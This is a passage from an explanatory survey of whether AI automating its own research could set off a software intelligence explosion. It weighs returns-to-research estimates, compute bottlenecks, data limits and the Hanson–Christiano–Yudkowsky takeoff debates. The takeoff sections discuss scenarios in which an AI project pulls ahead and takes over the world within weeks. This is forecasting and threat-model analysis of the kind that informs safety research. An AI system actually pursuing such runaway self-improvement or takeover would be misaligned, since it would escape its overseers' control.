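The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). They treat growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each one. Everywhere they looked, in industries, products and firms, research effort had risen substantially and productivity had fallen sharply. Keeping up the regular doubling of chip density came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

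Thorstad cites this result and adds two others. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Developed countries spent over 60% more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, but crop yields grew 15% more slowly, so each dollar bought about half as much growth.

The chip figures suggest an explosion is much more plausible once the calculation includes output. At one doubling every two years, density doubled about 21.5 times between 1971 and 2014. An 18-fold increase in researchers is about 4.2 doublings. Dividing 21.5 by 4.2 gives an r of roughly 5, which means each doubling of density took only about 14% more research than the one before. Forethought reports similar ratios for computing power per dollar, about seven over the long run and about five for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022,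 though both may be overestimates.

The US economy as a whole is very different. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reports that its productivity, the output from given amounts of labour and capital, grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014. The number of researchers grew by 5.15% a year, so r is about 0.27. Bloom and colleagues get about 0.32 with a more elaborate method that assumes λ is 1. At 0.32, each doubling of productivity takes nearly nine times as much research as the last.

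Ideas got harder to find both in chip research and in the economy as a whole, but a feedback loop would explode with the returns seen in chip research and slow down with those seen in the whole economy.

### Thorstad's case for scepticism

Thorstad argues against the claim that the intelligence of self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above the human level. In Bostrom's example of such growth, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad puts the burden of proof on people who claim this kind of growth will happen. He gives any such claim a low probability before he looks at the evidence, so a few suggestive considerations can't make it likely.

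Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The first fish live in shallow water and are easy to catch, but later ones take hours, then days, then weeks. AI researchers might find it easier than people do to keep up with a growing body of knowledge, but they would still face the same hard problems that remain. Thorstad adds that even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

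But the workforce also compounds. If each doubling takes 14% more research than the last, as with chips, then after 20 doublings the research is about 15 times as hard and there are a million times as many AI researchers to do it. If each doubling takes 2.5 times as much, the research is about 90 million times as hard, and the same workforce is far too small to keep up. Many rounds of self-improvement magnify the difference between the two rates but don't determine which is larger.

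Thorstad also argues that ability rises more slowly than the inputs that produce it. He cites work by Thompson and colleagues showing that performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling rose only linearly as computing power grew exponentially. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, yet few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. If intelligence grows more slowly than computing power, exponential growth in intelligence requires computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

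This argument depends on the scale, as the earlier example of Elo ratings showed. Erdil and colleagues convert chess ratings into efficiency by treating a software improvement that adds about 99 points to a program's rating as equivalent to doubling the computer's speed. A linear rise in rating is then an exponential rise in efficiency, the quantity that most of the recent models track.

Thorstad's argument is much stronger against Chalmers, whose premise is that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent successors. Thorstad notes that the known scaling laws, which relate a model's errors to its size, data and computing power, fall short of this proportionality. The argument would also matter if AI companies used their efficiency gains to build smarter systems instead of running more of them.

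Thorstad's complaint about local evidence is harder to answer. He grants that research often has constant or even increasing returns in its early stages, and Chalmers's example of Turing comes from the beginning of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. Bostrom suggested that quick gains would follow once people could emulate a human brain on a computer, for instance from simplifying the simulation of its neurons. Thorstad finds this plausible but sees no reason to expect such gains to continue for long.

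The same complaint applies to the estimates of r for AI, because much of the data comes from the decade after 2012, when deep learning was taking over the field. An r above 1 in those years doesn't show that r will stay above 1 while efficiency rises by many factors of ten. Eth and Davidson accept that r must eventually fall, but see no good reason to expect the first AI systems that can do all the research to be close to the limit of efficiency. They expect developers to train those systems with orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain performs while growing up, which suggests that there will still be a lot of inefficiency to remove. They add that the sooner full automation arrives, the less time r will have had to fall.

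### Estimates of r

Erdil and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI estimated r for the US economy and for five kinds of software. These include linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of constraints, and SAT solvers, which determine whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. The figures for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, measure how little practice the system needs.

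| Field and period | Estimate of r | Measure of research effort |
|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1948–2014 | 0.25 (standard error 0.06) | Research spending divided by wages |
| Stockfish chess program, 2013–2024 | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) | Tests of new versions per day |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 1.08 (90% range 0.25 to 3.10) | Authors of papers |
| Image recognition, 2012–2022 | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) | Authors of papers |
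| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) | Authors of papers |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) | Authors of papers |

For both image recognition and reinforcement learning, the probability of a value above 1 is more than 75%. Only the range for SAT solvers is entirely above 1, and the data behind it are weak. Erdil and colleagues assumed that the software's performance doubled every two years, as in Moore's law, because another paper's abstract had claimed that better software mattered at least as much as better hardware.

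The bottom four fields each had only one data point, an average rate of progress. The estimates for these fields therefore started from a prior, a spread of values considered plausible before the data are taken into account. The prior for r was centred on 1, with a 90% range from 0.027 to 37.5. The single data point narrowed this range a great deal, but the narrowing assumes that Jones's equation is correct, which one data point can't test.

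The data constrain λ and β even less when they are estimated separately. For image recognition, the central value of λ is 1.41, but the 90% range runs from 0.29 to 6.02. This uncertainty may explain the puzzling λ of 1.40 in the supplement by Chan and colleagues, which averages figures from Ho and Whitfill. Ho co-wrote the 2024 survey, which estimates λ and β at 1.41 and 0.99 for image recognition and 1.48 and 1.02 for reinforcement learning. If Ho and Whitfill used the same method, their λ mostly reflects a prior that allowed any positive value, and it wouldn't be evidence that researchers make each other more productive. The survey also cites a review of other studies that instead found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding researchers.

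It would also mean that the supplement's r of 1.39 does not independently confirm the survey's results. Eth and Davidson rely on the survey too, so the published estimates agree partly because they share data.

Chess is the only software field in the table with frequent measurements, and there the simple method of dividing one growth rate by the other is badly wrong. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year while the number of tests grew by 23%, so the simple method gives 2.4. Erdil and colleagues instead fitted the whole equation to 255 measurements and estimated 0.825. At that value, 23% more testing each year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19%, which means that much of the 55% growth rate must have been temporary.

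If the ratio for image recognition is too high by the same factor, the true r in that field is about 0.5. The published data are too sparse to check whether it is. The chess result isn't clearly below 1 either, given its standard error. It also measures the returns to running more tests on computers, which may differ from the returns to having more people think about the problem.

Forethought adds a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The median family of algorithms improved by 28% a year on large problems, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of 4. Eth and Davidson put little weight on this figure because nearly half of the families they looked at had hardly improved, and the median is just above that group. If slightly more families had stagnated, the same calculation would have given an r near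 zero.

They then adjust for what the efficiency data miss. Techniques that improve a model after its main training multiply the gains from better training, which might double r. New capabilities might double it again. Their best guess becomes roughly 1 to 4, which they lower to between 0.5 and 2 because hardware would be fixed during a software intelligence explosion. These adjustments are judgements, and any one of them could move r across the threshold of 1.

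Progress could still be fast even if diminishing returns outweigh the feedback. Eth and Davidson calculate what happens if r is 0.7 and software efficiency is doubling every month when AI takes over the research. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so growth slows from the start, but efficiency still rises about 30-fold in a bit under a year.

### Counting research effort

Image recognition shows how much depends on the measure of effort. Efficiency doubled every nine months from 2012 to 2022, or about 13.3 times. The simple ratio that Erdil and colleagues give for this field is 1.45, which implies that the number of authors doubled about 9.2 times:

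r = 13.3 / 9.2 = 1.45

If the real research effort grew twice as fast as the number of authors, it doubled 18.4 times and r is 0.72. If it grew half as fast as the number of authors, r is 2.9. The software improved by the same amount in all three cases, but an r of 0.72 implies a fizzle, while the other two values imply an explosion.

The estimate of r could be too low or too high. The number of authors doubled 9.2 times in a decade, which is nearly a 600-fold increase. Erdil and colleagues counted people who had published on both computer vision and deep learning, a combination that was still new in 2012. The number of people working on any kind of computer vision surely grew more slowly, and using it would raise r. The newcomers may also have been less productive than the pioneers, in which case effort grew more slowly than the headcount and r is too low. But if each researcher had more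 money and computing power every year, effort grew faster than the headcount, and r is too high.

Bloom and colleagues had the same problem. They wanted to include the price of light, which has an excellent historical record, but they couldn't work out whose research to count, because electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all made light cheaper. Critics have objected to the measures the study did use, especially for Moore's law, and say other reasonable choices would change the results.

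In the US data, productivity and the number of researchers rose together so closely, with a correlation of 0.974, that Erdil and colleagues treat 67 years of data as equivalent to about three independent observations for separating λ from β. They can't rule out that λ is zero, which would mean the extra researchers made no difference. In that case, the falling productivity of researchers wouldn't show whether ideas got harder to find.

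This doubt doesn't help the case for an explosion, because if adding human researchers didn't speed up progress, there is no obvious reason why adding AI researchers would. The evidence that research effort matters is better for Stockfish, where a model that includes an effect of testing fits significantly better than one without it. But some of the causation could run the other way, since people may have run more tests because progress looked promising.

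### How fast do algorithms improve?

The growth rate of efficiency, the other term in the ratio, is just as uncertain. For a given growth rate of effort, doubling the estimate of how fast algorithms improve doubles the estimate of r.

According to Forethought, OpenAI found that training efficiency doubled every 16 months for image recognition, every four months for Go and every 25 days for the video game Dota 2. The fastest of these rates is about 19 times the slowest, although the game figures are rougher and cover shorter periods. Estimates differ even within image recognition, where OpenAI found a doubling time of 16 months for 2012 to 2019 and Epoch found nine months for 2012 to 2022. If the number of authors grows as in the worked example, r is 0.82 with the 16-month doubling time and 1.45 with the nine-month one.

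For language models, the table shows what various rates would imply if research effort doubled every 12 months. That figure is only for illustration.

| Rate of progress in language models | Efficiency doubles every | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Price of running a model of a given ability | 3.6 months | 3.3 |
| Starting point used by Chan and colleagues | 4.5 months | 2.7 |
| Eth and Davidson's judgement | 6 months | 2.0 |
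| Epoch's estimate for training, 2012–2023 | 8 months (range 5 to 14) | 1.5 (0.9 to 2.4) |
| Gundlach and others, largest systems | 9 months | 1.3 |
| Gundlach and others, small systems | 20 months | 0.6 |

Some of these estimates differ because they cover different things. The price of running a model also falls when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits. Epoch's estimate leaves out most of what developers do after the main phase of training, such as fine-tuning a model or connecting it to other software. One such technique can improve a model more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, at least on some kinds of task. Eth and Davidson consider the eight-month estimate too cautious and the price figure too aggressive, and their six-month estimate is a compromise.

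The choice of rate affects a forecast twice, through r and through the speed at which an explosion begins. Chan and colleagues use a starting speed that is more recent than the history on which their r is based. If software now improves faster than it did in that history, r may have risen too. But if the number of researchers has also grown faster, r could be unchanged or lower.

Eth and Davidson suggest a mechanism that would fit the gap between large and small systems. When computing power grows, researchers can look for algorithms that work only at scales nobody has tried before, and each new scale may have its own easy discoveries. With hardware fixed, these easy discoveries would run out. The historical r would then be higher than the r in a software intelligence explosion, even if researchers had measured both efficiency and effort perfectly.

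## Can AI and computing power replace every other research input?

AI research needs researchers, a great deal of computing power for experiments, people who can judge which results matter, and data to train on. If AI multiplies the amount of thinking and nothing else grows, each extra AI researcher has less to work with and contributes less. The simple models leave this out because they treat labour as the only input that can run short, so progress could slow down even when the returns ratio r is well above 1.

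Cunningham and colleagues list several other inputs that could limit progress: data, human labour for the parts of research that AI does badly, and computing power for experiments, training and running the AI researchers. A shortage of one input matters less if a laboratory can easily make up for it with more of another.

### When one input runs short

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Suppose researchers' pay doubles relative to the price of computing power. A company that minimizes its costs will then use more computing power per researcher: four times as much if σ is 2, twice as much if σ is 1, and only 41% more if σ is 0.5.

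The constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES function, gives total research effort F on the assumption that σ is the same for every mix of inputs. With computing power K and labour L, it is

F = [γK^s + (1 − γ)L^s]^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight of computing power is γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. The formula is undefined at σ = 1, so K^γ L^(1−γ) replaces it there. In the table, computing power stays at 1, the two inputs have equal weight, and labour increases.

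| Labour | F when σ = 0.5 | F when σ = 0.83 | F when σ = 1 | F when σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 6.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 10 | 32 | 266 |
| 1 million | 2.00 | 24 | 1,000 | 250,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | No limit | No limit |

When σ is below 1, s is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows. Research effort therefore approaches a ceiling that only more computing power can raise. With σ at 0.5, the first tenfold increase in labour adds 82% to research effort, and all further increases together add only another 10%.

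Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses economists' estimates of σ to calculate limits on the speed of software progress. An estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing implies that unlimited AI labour would make progress about six times as fast as today (closer to five without rounding). The full range of estimates, from about 0.45 to 0.87, puts the limit between 2 and 100 times today's speed.

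A speed limit also changes the condition for an explosion. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) puts the CES function into Jones's equation, holds computing power fixed and lets AI supply the labour. It defines an explosion as the percentage growth rate of software quality rising without bound. If σ is above 1, an explosion still requires only that r exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1/(1 − γ). Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two-thirds of research spending goes on computing power, which would raise the threshold to 3. All their central estimates of r are below that.

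If σ is below 1, research effort eventually stops rising, and an explosion can happen only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Human researchers could then set off an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Progress can still speed up for a long time before the ceiling takes effect. With σ = 0.83, equal weights, λ = 1 and β = 0.25 (so r = 4), the growth rate of software efficiency rises until efficiency is 243 times its starting level, when growth is 92% faster than at the start. The growth rate then declines, but doesn't return to its starting value until efficiency has increased about 200,000-fold.

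### Four companies and two answers

Factories may be a poor guide to AI laboratories, so Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure σ in AI research itself. They assembled 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The data include staff numbers, average pay, the rental price of AI chips and the computing power used for training. Their only figure for research computing came from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024. They applied that fraction to every company in every year.

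The first specification combines labour with raw computing power. Computing became much cheaper relative to pay, and the companies responded by using far more of it per employee. The estimate of σ is 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which means that when pay doubles relative to the price of computing, companies use about six times as much computing power per employee. On this evidence, the two inputs are good substitutes.

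The second specification replaces computing power with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than pay, even though each calculation got cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing. When buyers spend a larger share of their budget on something as it gets more expensive, it is usually hard to replace. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would contribute nothing.

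The assumption about the one-third fraction is a particular problem for the second estimate because, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge, it amounts to assuming that the number of these large experiments has never changed. Once the regression controls for training compute, only the number of staff is left to explain, and σ comes out near zero because staff numbers hardly changed with relative prices. This is weak evidence about what a thousandfold increase in labour would do.

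The first estimate is fragile as well. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold. With equal weights it implies a ceiling of about 325 times the current research effort, where the main estimate implies none. (Its standard error is 0.10, so it isn't clearly below 1 either.)

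There are reasons to prefer each specification. If raw computing power were the right input, controlling for the size of training runs shouldn't change σ, but it changes σ a great deal. The data for the first specification are better, however. Forethought adds that the world's supply of AI computing power has grown more slowly than the largest training runs, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years. If those experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Forethought sees no sign that it did.

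More data of the same kind would probably not settle the question. Computing got cheaper, models got bigger and companies hired more people in the same decade. Each company also chose its staff and its computing power together, often for reasons that outsiders can't observe. No company has multiplied its researchers many times over while keeping its computing power the same, which is the case the theory is about.

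Ho and Whitfill therefore propose experiments. One would give researchers different computing budgets at random and compare how much they discover. It wouldn't need a huge number of researchers, because in the CES function, giving the same researchers a thousandth of the computing power produces the same ratio of inputs as having a thousand times as many researchers. Another would test whether algorithms that do well in small training runs also do well in large ones. Ho and Whitfill also suggest varying algorithms and training data separately, to find out how much of the measured progress in software came from better data. But testing an idea at the scale of the leading models takes enough computing power to train one, and few organisations have that much. Ho and Whitfill doubt that experiments alone would resolve the dispute.

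### Cheaper and better-chosen experiments

Better software can also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Forethought argues that if software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. The number of experiments then grows along with the AI workforce. Since doubling both inputs of a CES function doubles F for any value of σ, the ceiling disappears and the condition for an explosion is again that r exceeds 1.

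This only works if the experiments stay at a given level of capability. When a company also uses its better software to make its leading model more capable, experiments near that frontier need more compute in the same proportion, so the number it can run stays the same, as Whitfill and Wu note. A company could avoid this by keeping its leading model at one level and training it with less and less compute, but that would give it more AI researchers without making them any smarter.

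Researchers might be able to test ideas on small models instead of large ones. If results at a thousandth of the scale carried over, a company could run a thousand experiments with the computing power that one full-scale experiment takes. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed saving like this doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. For AI to change them, it would have to keep getting better at learning from ever smaller tests. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) describes a discouraging finding, which is roughly that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale take the most computing power to find and validate.

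AI might instead choose its experiments more wisely. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee rather than its median one. The median guess was a factor of six. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but if they are roughly right, researchers now use a lot of computing power on experiments that a better researcher would skip or design differently.

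AI systems that already do research provide a little evidence. *PrimeScientist* (2026) describes an agent that plans which directions are worth testing. On a set of code-optimisation problems, it achieved a higher total reward than another agent, with fewer attempts. Both agents had the same budget for reading and writing text, but the comparison didn't equalise their chip time, so it doesn't establish that the planning agent used less computing power.

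*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) gave OpenAI's Codex agent faster chips for eight research problems. The average score from an automated reviewer fell from 4.51 to 4.26, and the paper concludes that the agent's ability to design experiments was the limiting factor. That may well be true of current agents on small problems, but chips could become the constraint once agents design experiments well. *TasteVal* (2026) measures skill at designing experiments more directly. One AI chooses experiments and interprets the results, with a limit of 40 hours on a single chip, and a separate AI writes and runs the code.

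Forethought expects σ in AI research to be between about 0.83 and 1, mainly because lower values imply speed limits it finds implausible. It argues that a huge workforce could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the process. It also notes that long-run estimates of σ in economics tend to be higher, possibly because firms eventually reorganise around whatever is abundant, and AI researchers might reorganise in days. It gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year despite the bottleneck. Forethought calls these judgements, which are partly informed by conversations with AI researchers, very tentative.

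### Why an explosion may need capability and efficiency

In the models so far, AI can do everything that human researchers do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) drops that assumption. Tadepalli finds it implausible that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than a leading researcher such as Alec Radford, yet he argues that this follows from Jones's equation, which simply adds researchers up. By the same logic, enough copies of a mediocre AI could replace an excellent one.

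His model divides AI research into tasks that can only partly replace each other (σ is below 1). Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research output each unit of computing power produces on those tasks. The company has a fixed number of people and a fixed amount of computing power, and it assigns both to the tasks where they help most.

The table gives an example for a laboratory with 100 human researchers and a σ of 0.5. AI labour is the number of human researchers it would take to do the same work on the tasks AI can handle. The laboratory's total output is in the same units and would be 100 without AI.

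| AI labour | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% | AI can do 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 364 | 1,099 | 1,100 |
| 100,000 | 400 | 9,251 | 92,584 |

If AI can do only half of the tasks, making it 100 times as efficient raises output by 10%, because people become the constraint. Economists call this a Baumol effect. With AI labour at 1,000, raising the share of tasks it can do from 90% to 99% adds almost nothing to output, because the company spreads the same computing power over more tasks. The large gains come from improving both AI's efficiency and the share of tasks it can do.

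Tadepalli turns this into two conditions. Efficiency returns are the earlier r, except that what counts is the cost of running AI rather than training it. Capability returns concern the ceiling that human-only tasks place on research: how many times it doubles when cumulative research doubles. In the example that ceiling is 400 when AI can do half of the tasks and 10,000 when it can do 90%. An explosion requires both returns to be above 1, and a surplus in one can't make up for a shortfall in the other. (In this model, growth that keeps accelerating also reaches infinity in finite time.)

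Whitfill and Wu found that a σ below 1 practically rules out an explosion, but Tadepalli's model allows one because AI keeps taking over tasks. The human share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, so the ceiling keeps rising.

### Tadepalli's estimates

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns by combining four measures of how fast AI gets cheaper at a given level of performance. Together they imply that efficiency doubles about every 9 months, while research staff at the leading companies double about every 9.7 months. The ratio of these growth rates gives efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

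The four measures give very different returns. Tadepalli gives half of the weight to the falling price of running openly available models on graduate-level science questions, adjusted for better hardware. Used alone, that measure would give returns of 1.36. The lowest measure counts only techniques that help at every scale. These improved efficiency by a factor of 2.6 between 2012 and 2023, which would give returns of about 0.1. Tadepalli gives this measure one-sixth of the weight. If it had half, with the rest split equally among the others, the combined figure would be 0.65.

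Computing power doesn't grow in a software explosion, which is a reason to give the low measure more weight. That measure is probably too pessimistic by itself, since a company with enormous but fixed computing power could still discover techniques that work only at that size. In a later article on data, even Forethought, which is more optimistic about an explosion, accepts that reliance on growing scale could halve r and "very plausibly block" an explosion.

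Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of the tasks in AI research. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to software. He then estimates how research work is spread over tasks of different lengths, and finds that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that people still do. From this he estimates capability returns of 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

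The 60% comes from only 15 tasks, which are all the tasks in METR's set that took people more than four hours and had measured completion times. The longest took 18.5 hours. If the calculation includes tasks that took as little as one hour, the figure falls to about 30% and the capability returns to about 1.4. The capability estimate also takes its σ of 0.61 from a model of AI's effect on the whole economy. Tadepalli says no estimate exists for tasks within AI research.

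A more basic problem is that he equates a task's length with its difficulty, assuming that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. An experienced researcher might take ten minutes to decide whether a surprising result is worth following up, yet an AI that can complete day-long programming tasks might still be unable to make that decision. METR's tasks have a clear scope and automatic scoring, which such decisions lack. If the last tasks to need people are short ones of this kind, a longer horizon will do less to remove the human bottleneck than the estimate implies.

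To combine the uncertainties, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with the inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges.

| Returns above 1 | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both (an explosion) | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

He says the 49% depends on the ranges he chose and so is not the probability of an explosion. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier bottleneck, because it had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%, and the rest comes from how efficiency progress combines with those inputs. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

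These results leave out two of the shortages that worry sceptics most, because Tadepalli's model uses computing power only to run AI researchers. Neither training nor experiments can hold those researchers back. If experiments are essential and hardware limits how many can be run, research would reach a ceiling however high the two returns were. The 49% figure therefore applies to a world where experiments aren't a bottleneck.

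The model also leaves out AI that chooses what to work on better than any human researcher. It treats such a system as merely more efficient, so within a single task, enough passable judgement can still substitute for superb judgement. Tadepalli concedes that his own objection about Radford applies here, but he finds the assumption easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole.

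### Training data

Forethought doubts that the quantity of data will limit progress, although so much data comes from people that it might seem to be the input AI is least able to supply. Better software needs less data as well as less computing power, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment.

Data quality is harder to maintain. Developers have improved their data largely by extracting what human experts already know. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its AI to learn from. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to produce better examples than any that exist.

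AI systems may also struggle to use new methods, a problem Forethought calls a paradigm tax. They understand current techniques partly because people have written millions of explanations and programs that use them. An AI that invents a replacement would have no such material to learn from, so it could be worse than a human researcher at using its own invention until it generates enough training material or learns to manage with less.

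Forethought expects both problems to slow an explosion without stopping it from accelerating, because they make every stage harder by about the same proportion. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 10, 8 and 6.4 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 15, 12 and 9.6 months, and progress still speeds up. But if the extra difficulty grows, so that the improvements take 50%, 88% and 134% longer, each takes 15 months and progress no longer speeds up.

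Which of these is more realistic probably depends on how AI can tell good examples from bad ones. This is easy when a computer can check the answers. But the only real way to check a judgement about which research to pursue may be to do the research, which takes experiments.

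## Would an explosion be fast?

A feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns, never run short of any input, and still take decades to change much. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano have both argued that AI will change the world gradually, but they mean different things by "gradually". Hanson doubts that a single project could leave everyone else behind. Christiano expects the whole economy to speed up noticeably for years before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful.

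### Hanson's doubts about a local explosion

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's description of a local explosion, which Hanson doubts will happen. In this scenario, a small team with a tiny share of the world's resources finds a big innovation in AI software, applies it to its own system and quickly pulls ahead. In the versions Hanson criticises, a system that would lose to a single well-equipped person takes over the world only weeks later.

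Hanson thinks intelligence is just a name for being good at many mental tasks, each of which uses many separate modules of a brain or a program. A system that beat everyone else at all these tasks would need thousands of better modules, and he thinks no single discovery could supply them. He compares expecting such a discovery to a mistake someone might have made in the year 1000. Having heard that industry was coming and involved iron and coal, they might have imagined a blacksmith forging it alone.

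He accepts that better software makes it easier to write more software, but this helps everyone who writes software, not just one team. Suppose a project starts with a thousandth of the world's research capacity. To match everyone else combined, it has to double its capacity about ten more times than they do. If everyone's capacity grows at the same percentage rate, the project's share stays at a thousandth.

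The world as a whole could still grow very fast on this view. Hanson divides history into long periods of exponential growth, each with a much shorter doubling time than the last, and extrapolates from the pattern. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects that predictions should be based on causes rather than trends. To predict whether a 100-megaton bomb on New York would kill everyone on Earth, for example, one would start with the energy it releases and the economic importance of the region.

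Yudkowsky and Hanson debated local explosions in blog posts in 2008, later collected in a book by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues. Yudkowsky's main counterexample was the human brain. Natural selection worked on every species at once, yet one species outpaced all the others with a brain much like a chimpanzee's. He developed this point in a discussion with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), arguing that natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so a small change to a chimpanzee-like design must have improved performance in a great many areas together. That is hard to explain if each area needs its own better modules. Yudkowsky also expects an AI to read its own code, copy itself and experiment on the copies, which people can't do with their brains.

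Large language models support Yudkowsky on one point, since a single training process gives one system a wide range of abilities. But they don't show whether one project could keep its lead, because other companies can train similar systems. The growth equations can't show this either, because they have no variable for rivals.

### Christiano's gradual takeoff

People who study this question often use "takeoff" for the transition from AI with little influence on the world to AI with overwhelming influence. AI Impacts, a research group, compares two definitions of takeoff speed. Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

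In Christiano's "slow" takeoff, the world economy doubles in four years, which takes growth of 19% a year, and then grows even faster. The economy now doubles in about 15 years, by Hanson's figure, so a four-year doubling is about four times as fast as today's growth.

Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that already has almost as much effect on economic growth and military power. A slow takeoff therefore means that AI has large effects sooner, before the most powerful systems exist.

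Yudkowsky replies that smooth progress in a technology doesn't imply smooth progress in its effects. The first nuclear pile was very nearly able to sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did so, but no earlier pile had produced much power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first aeroplane, but these weren't working aeroplanes that just flew more slowly. He also thinks regulation and bureaucracy will keep weaker AI from doing much for the economy. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves very little time if approval takes months. He expects world output to stay on trend until an AI can get around such obstacles, and then to leave the trend abruptly.

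Christiano had anticipated the chimpanzee example. He argues that chimpanzees are useless at technology because evolution never selected them for it, whereas developers will try to make AI as useful as possible at every stage. Yudkowsky answers that this shows only that the two cases differ, not that AI's usefulness will rise smoothly.

Christiano's argument seems stronger for abilities that companies can sell at every level of quality, such as programming, than for abilities that are worth little until they are complete, such as running a laboratory unsupervised. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky grants that progress may look gradual in retrospect, once people know what to plot.

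Using world output as the measure also creates a problem, which *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes. AI could develop gradually and still have little effect on the total until just before it dominates the economy. Suppose the AI part of the economy quadruples every year while everything else grows by 3% a year. World output first doubles within a year when AI starts that year at about a third of the total. In the four years before that, output rises by only 67%, so the takeoff fails Christiano's test for a slow one even though neither part's growth rate ever increased.

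Gradual change can also be over quickly. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes an earlier model by Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do 100%. In the model, AI becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

### The exponent doesn't set the speed

Growth can be explosive in the mathematical sense without being fast. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, the growth exponent is 1.39 and the singularity comes after 16.7 months. The same equation gives these dates for different starting speeds.

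| Doubling time at the starting pace | Ten times the starting pace after | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3.3 months | 3.7 months |
| 4.5 months | 15 months | 16.7 months |
| 3 years | 10 years | 11 years |
| 15 years | 50 years | 55 years |

The curve has the same shape in every row, stretched or squeezed in time. The exponent fixes the shape, and the starting pace, which has to come from somewhere else, fixes the scale. (The exponent still affects the date once the starting pace is known. If p were 1.1, the 4.5-month row would reach infinity after 5.4 years.)

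An ordinary exponential can easily stay ahead of an explosive curve for years. On the explosive curve in the three-year row, software efficiency rises about 375-fold in ten years. If efficiency instead doubled at a constant rate, once every 4.5 months, it would rise about 100-million-fold in the same time. The explosive curve overtakes this exponential little more than a day before its singularity.

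So a person could accept that r is above 1, which would make a software intelligence explosion possible, and still expect the explosion to take longer than a typical career.

### A test for a singularity

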